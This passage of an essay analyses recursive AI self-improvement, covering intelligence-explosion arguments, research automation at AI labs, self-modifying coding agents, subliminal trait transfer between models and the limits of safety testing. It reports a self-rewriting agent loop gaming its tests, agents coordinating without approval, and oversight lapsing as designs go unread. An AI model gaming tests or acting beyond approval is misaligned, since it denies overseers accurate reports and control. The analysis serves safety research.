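Hall thinks the strongest argument for universality is the example of the scientific community. Each scientist has a limited memory, learns slowly and eventually dies, but science as a whole has no obvious limit. Scientists have repeatedly overturned their own assumptions and reached counterintuitive ideas. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which could learn whatever the scientific community can.

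The example of science is a good reply to the argument from animals, because a group can go far beyond what any member could do alone. It is weaker evidence that improvement has no limit. Science has grown partly because more people have worked on it with more money, and it has improved human knowledge and tools much more than human brains. Scientists also learn by experiment, so their progress does not come from thought alone. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science is at least one example of it. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that nobody has found a general barrier and that some systems have improved for a very long time.

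### Good's argument and Chalmers's induction

The heating engineers' loop produces better and better controllers, but it doesn't get better at designing them. Recursive self-improvement requires the product to be a better designer than the system that built it. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

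The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts with AI₀, the designer of the first machine that is more intelligent than any human. AI₀ may itself be human. The machine, AI₁, is more intelligent than AI₀ by some factor δ. Chalmers then assumes that more intelligent systems are better designers in at least the same proportion. Since AI₀ could build something δ times as intelligent as itself, AI₁ can too, and so can every machine after it. If G measures intelligence, then after n generations

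G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀)

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as AI₀.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about the premise that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The argument also needs a method of creating intelligence that can be improved to create greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but no improvement in how people reproduce will turn their children into geniuses. Even a system that could build its successor might not do so, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers considers a lack of will, or active prevention, the most likely obstacle.

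The ability that amplifies itself could be programming rather than general intelligence, if good programs can write better programs. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, and Chalmers regards the strength of those correlations as an open question. If they are strong, a self-improvement loop aimed only at better programming would also produce abilities that nobody requested.

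### Diminishing returns

Chalmers takes diminishing returns to be perhaps the most serious objection to the proportionality thesis. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

so even an infinite series of machines would never be more than about 21% better than the original.

Similarly, programmers can run an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. The compiler becomes faster but gains no new methods for saving time. Yampolskiy suggests that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with further passes soon adding nothing.

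Returns can decline without leading to a ceiling. If the nth generation gained 10%/n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would eventually pass any level, but doubling it would take more than 600 generations. An observer who saw only the first two gains could not tell this series from the previous one.

Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability can have large effects. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. Chalmers adds that even a limited gain in intelligence could have dramatic effects if combined with a large gain in speed. Hall estimates that a human-level AI running 1,000 times faster than a person could take a college course in ten minutes. Both of Chalmers's replies are plausible, but neither shows that the gains would continue at the same rate.

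The question is difficult partly because "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Chalmers accepts that his argument can succeed on one scale and fail on another, so he restricts it to scales that match people's intuitive sense of intelligence.

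Researchers also disagree about what to measure. As Ord explains, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than as the skills it already has. By that standard, a model that gained skills only because its developers gave it more data and computing power would not be more intelligent, and its test scores would be poor evidence for proportionality.

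### What explosive growth would require

Economists who model this process often write

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, t is time and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, describe sustained growth of this second kind as a strong assumption.

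Ord explains where a value of r above 1 could come from. In a standard model by the economist Charles Jones, technology A improves at a rate proportional to

L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is positive, because good ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of people, progress in this model is slower than exponential. But if the researchers are programs and A is their efficiency, doubling A allows twice as many of them to run on the same computers. Replacing L with a multiple of A gives

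r = 1 + λ − β

so growth is explosive if λ is greater than β. In other words, the benefit of extra researchers has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

Ord's main objection is that these equations treat improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of the nth cycle the generation time, Tₙ, and writes ΔAₙ for the capability that the cycle adds. He proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

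T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

The condition on time is the hard one to meet. If every cycle takes at least a month, at most 120 cycles fit in a decade, and the sum of 120 finite gains is finite, however large each one is.

Ord illustrates the condition with an example that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

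2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Suppose that no cycle can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take 46.5 months and the sixth takes one month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. Their speed would keep doubling every month, increasing by a factor of 4,096 each year, until they reached some other limit.

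Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink toward zero. Some cycles, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model, take only seconds, but they change a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades. He therefore expects any explosion to speed up while cycles are getting shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

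This makes a literal singularity unlikely but is not very reassuring. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, we would see a decade's progress every year. His analysis also implies that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from early measurements alone, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times change later.

### Where does new information come from?

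A program that improves itself without outside input can gain very little information. Yampolskiy describes a proof of this by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. If such a program rewrites itself n times, anyone who has the original program and the number n can recreate the final version by running the original. The final version therefore contains at most about log₂ n more bits of information than the original, which is about 20 bits after a million rewrites.

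This limits a program's information but not its ability, since AlphaGo Zero got its skill from the rules of Go and games against itself. But an isolated heating controller could not calculate how often a particular family opens its windows. For most purposes, a self-improving system needs outside information, which it can get in several ways.

Training data is the most familiar source. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Models can write more text, but those trained carelessly on their own output tend to stagnate or get worse. A better method is to give a model extra computing time to produce answers, keep the best ones, and train the next model on them. Like AlphaGo Zero's self-play, this works only if there is a way to tell which results are best.

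The evaluator may therefore matter more than the supply of data. Zhang and colleagues review experiments in which language models revised their own work. Improvement usually stopped after a few rounds, and some models made their answers worse without outside feedback. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code, depends on tests that people designed. A proof checker or a working program provides reliable feedback with little effort, so self-improvement loops can make substantial progress in mathematics and software. Nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence, especially above the human level, and Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall for this reason.

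Experiments provide information that no existing text contains, but they take time. An AI researcher that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person still has to wait for a large training run to finish. Better judgement could reduce the number of experiments needed. Manufacturing hardware causes a similar delay, because a program can design a chip in an afternoon but cannot make the factory produce it any sooner.

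These delays matter more as everything else speeds up. If AI does a fraction a of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the whole job about 5.3 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the job would be only ten times faster. For a larger speedup, AI would have to take over or shorten the remaining tenth.

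### How far has the loop closed?

Programming has become one of the things AI does best, contrary to what Hall expected in 2007. He saw little cause for alarm, partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems, though they have to check it line by line.

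AI research involves more than writing code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%. The rate also depends on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

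| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The 46% figure covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, so it does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

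Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* examines how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated closely with people. Anthropic found no area in which Claude identified a problem, solved it, tested the solution and put it into use without human involvement.

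People still make most decisions about the direction of research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that its staff "set our research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue", and decide whether to deploy a system. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at that time needed at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that agents rarely did high-level planning. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also have trouble planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

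AI may be starting to contribute some of the main ideas behind new models. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every main idea to people.

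All this activity has not yet produced an obvious explosion. By October, agents at OpenAI were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. The Russian report also gives figures from Epoch AI's index of AI capability. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's own estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The difference is about 17% and may come partly from the different models and periods. But research done in October takes months to reach a finished model, so we can't tell much from these figures about what the latest agents have contributed.

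Schlak interviewed two researchers who disagree about how soon AI will be able to improve itself without people. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, said that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve. He thinks verification is the main gap, because self-improvement may stop after one round if the AI can't tell whether its work is good. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refining. He puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune has relevant expertise, but he also has a reason to be optimistic because he co-founded a company to build such an AI.

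## Do repeated cycles make unintended capabilities more likely?

Repeated design cycles may be enough to produce unintended capabilities, even without an intelligence explosion, because each cycle gives an unrequested function another chance to arise and get past the tests. There are further concerns when AI systems help build their successors. The successors may inherit functions that nobody noticed, the loop that produces the designs may also produce the tests, and people may stop reading the designs.

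### How small chances add up

Suppose that each cycle adds an unintended function with probability a, and that tests catch a share c of these functions. The chance that a function arises and slips through in any one cycle is a(1 − c). If the cycles are independent, the chance that at least one function has slipped through after n cycles is

P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − c))^n

With a at 2%, the results are:

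| Share that tests catch | After 10 cycles | After 100 cycles | After 500 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| None | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

These rates are invented, and most unintended functions would probably be harmless. But the table shows how much better tests need to be for longer runs. Tests that catch 90% of unintended functions miss a fifth as many as tests that catch half, and running five times as many cycles cancels that advantage.

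The same arithmetic applies to a loop whose designer never changes. Recursion matters if it makes the cycles faster, changes a or c, or makes what happens in one cycle depend on earlier cycles.

### Why the cycles are not independent

A loop usually runs the same tests in every cycle, so it repeats their mistakes. Suppose the tests catch every unintended function in nine loops out of ten, and none in the tenth. The average catch rate is still 90%, but the chance that a loop lets at least one function through in 100 cycles falls from 18% under the independent model to about 9%. But a loop whose tests catch nothing lets through two functions on average. When tests share blind spots, the independent model therefore overstates the risk of at least one failure and understates the risk of several in the same loop.

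The tests can also catch a smaller share of unintended functions as a run continues, because the loop keeps whatever passes. Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to recognise his test environment this way. If the share that the tests miss rose steadily from 10% to 50% over 100 cycles, the chance of their missing at least one unintended function would be about 45%.

Whether a design still contains an unintended function also depends on inheritance. The model counts every such function that ever got past the tests, including those that later changes removed. Suppose the tests catch 90% of these functions, and each one they miss has a 10% chance of disappearing in any later cycle. The chance that the design contains one after 100 cycles is then only about 2%, but it rises to about 12% if the chance of disappearing is 1%. Functions that raise the score will tend to last, since designs that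 lose them score lower. An unused by-product, like the humidity signal in case A, can disappear at any time, but a later cycle can put it to use before then.

### A coding agent that rewrote itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on such a loop, in which a coding agent edits its own program. The agent is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

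The first agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a simple program around it with two tools. One ran commands, and the other viewed or overwrote whole files. Each cycle then had four steps:

1. The loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
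3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The loop tests the new agent on programming tasks, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects. After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

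Self-improvement accounted for only part of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench. When the original agent made all the changes, the score still rose 19 points, to 39%. But self-improvement increased the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to about 51%. Over 80 cycles, that is roughly 41 working designs instead of 26.

The archive was even more important. Without it, each agent had to build on the latest version, and the score reached only 23%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Keeping such designs helps a loop escape dead ends, but it also preserves any unrequested functions they contain.

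Zhang and colleagues asked only for better coding, and the agents chose how to achieve it. The agents replaced a tool that rewrote whole files with one that could edit a particular piece of text. They also added a procedure that attempts a task several times and uses a language model to pick the best result. These changes belong in case C because the parent agents proposed them as ways to reach the assigned goal. They are weak examples of unintended capabilities, since they mostly help with programming and the underlying model could already compare answers.

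Some of the changes also helped outside the original setting. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first agent. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the first agent when either was switched to one of two other models.

The loop also sometimes gamed its tests. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but warn that if the tests leave out a property such as safety, the loop could amplify the resulting faults over many generations. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) similarly argues that when agents update themselves, new risks can arise as side effects of routine self-improvement, without any attacker.

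### What the successors inherited

Several systems have since built on the Darwin Gödel Machine. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting agents rewrite the procedure that determines what to improve, which people had written in the original system. While working on two tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, the agents added, without being asked, a memory that lasts from one cycle to the next and a program that tracks which changes have helped.

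The team then applied the evolved improvement procedure to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 cycles it produced a grader that scored 0.62 out of 1, while the original procedure typically produced one that scored zero. This gap overstates the evolved procedure's advantage, because the starting grader scored zero for answering in the wrong format. When the agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 cycles, those that started with the evolved procedure reached 0.64 and those that started without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance.

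This is good evidence that unrequested functions can carry over from one job to another, but weaker evidence about unnoticed functions, because the researchers logged every change and found these by looking.

People still controlled the tests in these experiments, and *Hyperagents* states that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes a system as a precursor to recursive self-improvement if its rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay fixed. More cycles do not always make a system more capable. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatically evolving the code around a model did not consistently beat giving the model more computation per task. It also describes an earlier self-improving program that improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with weaker models.

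### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The agents in these experiments inherited code, which people can read. A model can also inherit traits from data that another model wrote, even when the data seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

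1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it becomes more likely to choose cats.

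The usual explanation is that training adjusts the student's weights until it produces numbers like the teacher's. Because both models started from the same weights, the adjustment also makes the student's other behaviour more like the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that the effect depends mainly on a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

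Subliminal learning is much weaker between models with different origins. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared control students with students trained on numbers generated by a teacher biased toward an animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the teacher's animal more readily than every control did, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

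The effect can also be fragile. In one test by Nief and colleagues, training raised the chance that a student would name the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but the chance was only about 13% without them. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so the adapter cannot be the whole explanation.

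Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that skills can pass between models in the same way as preferences, such as a liking for wolves. They taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could have learned from existing text. A student model trained on the teacher's unrelated writing could then explain 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. When it learned from the teacher's text alone, it explained none of the variation.

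Training on ordinary text was enough to strengthen a skill the student model already had. After the student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

AI developers often train new models on the output of earlier ones, so an unnoticed ability could pass to a successor through data that look clean. The ability would probably fade unless something renewed it, because the students in these experiments never matched their teachers. If each generation passed on half of the ability, about 3% would remain after five generations. Selection would counteract this fading if the ability raised a model's score.

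Developers would also have trouble blocking a trait they had not noticed. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing prevention methods require developers to know which trait the teacher is passing on. Using a teacher with a different origin should usually help, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects.

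### Evaluators built by the same loop

Suppose two tests each miss 10% of unintended functions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of those functions get past both tests, but if both tests miss the same functions, 10% do. A design AI that has never connected humidity with people being at home will not know to avoid building a device that detects occupancy from humidity, or to write a test for one.

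An evaluator can also pass on its own traits. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored them. The student saw only the scores, but in 17 of 48 set-ups its preferences shifted toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small; one, for example, changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another family of models, which is a good reason to choose an evaluator that is not closely related to the system it judges.

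Running every new agent on a set of tasks is expensive, so *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents can inspect one another's changes and decide which to keep without testing them. This would allow more cycles for the same money, but the agents' judgement would then determine both which functions arise and which survive, so a and c could no longer vary independently.

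### Designs that people no longer read

People can catch some of what the tests miss by reading the designs. Suppose the tests catch 90% of unintended functions and readers spot half of the rest. If people read every design, the risk over 100 cycles falls from 18% to about 10%. If the loop then becomes ten times faster and they can read only one design in ten, the risk returns to about 17%, and the 100 cycles take a tenth of the time.

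*Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them. Requiring human approval for each step may not solve this. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, suggests that people might stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and wonders whether the judge would ever overrule the computer. An AI that is better than people at research would be even harder to contradict.

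A common proposal is to have AI do the safety research as well. Conitzer thinks AI can help, but that if people handed over all of the work, the AI they gave it to would be their last contribution to the problem. They would have to get that AI right without understanding what it would go on to build.

Good records make the problem more manageable. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a full history of its agents, so engineers who discover an odd function can trace it to the change that introduced it and check every descendant. Records are less useful when training has spread a function across a model's weights, and engineers cannot detect a preference for cats, for example, by reading a list of numbers.

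### Would an AI build a successor it could not vouch for?

The loop might also stop because the AI running it declines to continue. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear AI. He notes that the AI's "fears" and "goals" can be read as metaphors, since the argument only requires a system that acts as if it had them.

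Salib imagines an AI that developers have rewarded for making paper clips. During training, it may have come to value bending metal, because bending usually earned the reward. If it trains a better successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The two would compete for metal. The first AI cannot copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal is scattered across billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret.

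Such mistakes do happen in training. In one experiment that Salib cites, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, and during training there were always fewer keys than chests. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognise this danger, improve itself, and make a successor share its goals. If it could ensure shared goals first, it could improve itself without a pause. But he expects these abilities to arrive in order of difficulty. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to guarantee a successor's goals. An AI would therefore see the risk before it could build a successor, and would wait until it could do so safely. Salib predicts that progress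 would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

The main reply to Salib is that many improvements do not require a successor. An AI could run on faster chips, gather more information, build better tools, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each job. Salib answers that copies might compete if each had goals about itself, and that a very large speedup could change a system's priorities. He also says that making better hardware might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

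Those answers are reasonable for drastic changes but not for small ones like a better file editor. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench while its underlying model stayed frozen, so any goals in that model's weights stayed the same. The AI also may not be the one deciding, since developers choose to run these loops and OpenAI's agents already carry out research tasks that its staff assign. An AI that expected people to replace it anyway would also have less to lose by building its own successor.

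Even if Salib is right, his argument applies only to systems that can recognise the danger and act on it. A simple evolutionary loop can't do either, and will keep running until somebody stops it. An improvement that leaves an AI's goals unchanged can also add an unintended capability. For example, if a heating design AI gave itself a lasting memory to track which designs worked, that memory could also record when each family was out.

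## What would have to be true for such a capability to cause a catastrophe?

A controller that records when a family is out could help a burglar, but that would not be a catastrophe. Here, a catastrophe means harm on the scale of a whole society, such as a pandemic or a power failure that lasts for months. For an unintended capability to cause one, four things would have to be true:

1. The capability is powerful enough to do that much harm.
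2. The developers fail to notice it, or notice it and fail to contain it.
3. Some person or system uses it harmfully.
4. Nobody stops the harm in time.

The chance of a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of four conditions, each estimated assuming the earlier ones hold. That product is 1 in 10,000 if each probability is 10%, and about 6% if each is 50%.

Multiplying the average probabilities of the four conditions can badly understate the risk when the conditions tend to hold together. Suppose each condition has a 10% chance of holding in nine out of ten equally likely futures and an 80% chance in the tenth, perhaps because AI improves very quickly there. Each condition then has an average probability of 17%, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.08%. The correct figure is about 4%, nearly 50 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the tenth future.

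In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki break the problem down in a similar way. They ask which barriers would have to fail for a dangerous capability to lead to disaster, and warn that barriers that share equipment, data or assumptions can fail together. They add that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. They do not estimate the probability of extinction.

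### Is the capability powerful enough?

Most of the unintended capabilities described so far were small. An evolved circuit's ability to pick up radio waves, for example, is harmless. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting security flaws is much more serious, though people dispute whether it was unintended.

A modest ability can do great harm if enough systems share it. Suppose the same heating controller runs in ten million homes, each with a 3-kilowatt heater, and some rare combination of readings makes it turn the heater on. Nobody would notice this in one home, but if a change in the weather produced that combination in every home at once, demand for electricity would jump by 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large power stations.

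Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that a system need not outperform people at everything to hold an important position, and that widely shared models can produce the same error in many places. They add that these points do not show that today's systems could cause extinction. A system's influence also depends on what its operators let it do. A very capable model that can only give advice has fewer direct ways to cause harm than a weaker one that controls a power grid.

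A system does not need intelligence to evolve harmful abilities. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* mentions the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more complex than itself. However, the virus had a very long time to adapt to its hosts.

It is harder to judge how powerful a capability could become if AI systems began to design their own successors without people. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, the computer scientist Conitzer, who works on game theory, was in a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

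Conitzer thinks the answers varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out and produce only somewhat better AI. If it took off, he distinguishes three levels:

- A stronger version of today's AI, which hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily but acts mainly through computers.
- An AI that acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but still reasons in terms people can understand.
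- An AI whose way of thinking is beyond people, who see the world changing but cannot understand what is happening.

He compares people at the third level to a dog whose owner is deciding whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner but not about the move.

Conitzer does not know of anyone who has worked out which level to expect, or what it would depend on. The precautions needed against unintended capabilities differ by level. Better computer security would help at the first level but do little at the third. He also imagines an alien that can predict the result of any experiment in ordinary mechanics but has never thought of the wheel. Engineers might similarly be able to predict an AI system's response to each test without seeing what those responses make possible.

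### Would the developers notice?

Developers look for dangerous abilities with capability evaluations. They give a model tasks that require the ability, such as breaking into a prepared computer network, and record how far it gets. Success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have lacked a tool, enough time or a suitable instruction.

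The value of a failed test depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Let π be the developers' estimate, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let e be the chance that the test would reveal it if it were there. After a failed test, the estimate should fall to

π(1 − e) / (1 − πe)

If π is 20% and e is 90%, the estimate falls to about 2%. If e is only 30%, the estimate falls to about 15%, so the developers have learned very little. Repeating a poor test does not help much, because the same bad instruction is likely to fail every time.

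A different problem is that testing can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 uses. Developers who test it 10,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. Ten million uses by customers would then produce about 100 dangerous incidents on average. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises this concern about complex AI systems in general. It calls such testing "phenotypic", by analogy with a breeder who can see an animal's traits but not its genes, and argues that this is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures.

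Sienicki and Sienicki list other ways an evaluation can go wrong. Its tasks may leave out the relevant ability or cover too few conditions. Evaluators may also test parts separately when the danger comes from combining them. A controller that detects empty houses and a program that unlocks front doors could each pass a safety test, but together they could help someone commit burglary. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated with one another in ways the company had not approved, according to an August report by METR, an independent evaluator.

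All these tests depend on someone thinking of the ability in advance. Conitzer says that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone had clearly anticipated them. Developers can search more broadly by giving a model open-ended tasks or examining its internal signals, but they can't tell from either method when they have found everything.

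Noticing an ability also helps only if someone acts on it. Developers may misjudge how serious a finding is, or release the system anyway because they expect a competitor to release a similar one.

### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

Some people argue that testing is bound to fail because of a result that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Number all possible computer programs, and write φ_e for the function that program e computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. Let P be any set of such functions, for example those that never produce a certain output. Rice's theorem states that an algorithm can correctly decide, for every program e, whether

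φ_e ∈ P

only if P contains every function that a program can compute, or none of them.

Suppose, for example, that somebody had a perfect checker that could tell whether any given program would ever print the word "EMPTY". For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X with its output hidden and then prints "EMPTY". The new program prints the word if and only if X finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program will finish or run forever. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so the perfect checker can't exist.

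The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that it does not prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular program. For a heating controller with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can check all 1,048,576 combinations almost instantly. But if the controller's response depends on the last 24 hourly readings of those inputs, there are 2^480 combinations, or about 3 × 10^144. That is too many to check, so engineers would need a proof based on how the controller works.

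Fox also points out that the theorem covers only what a program computes, not how it does so. For instance, an algorithm can easily decide whether a program has more than 100 internal states. Fox therefore rejects the claim that it is necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral. Whether it is possible depends on how one defines those traits. The unused humidity signal in case A does not affect the controller's output, so Rice's theorem does not show that the signal is impossible to find, though finding it may still be hard.

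Developers could also get around the theorem by building only systems that they can check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned (roughly, whether it behaves as people want). But developers could build aligned systems from a limited set of operations that they had already proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop after a finite time. That would make systems easier to analyse, though a program can do harm before it stops.

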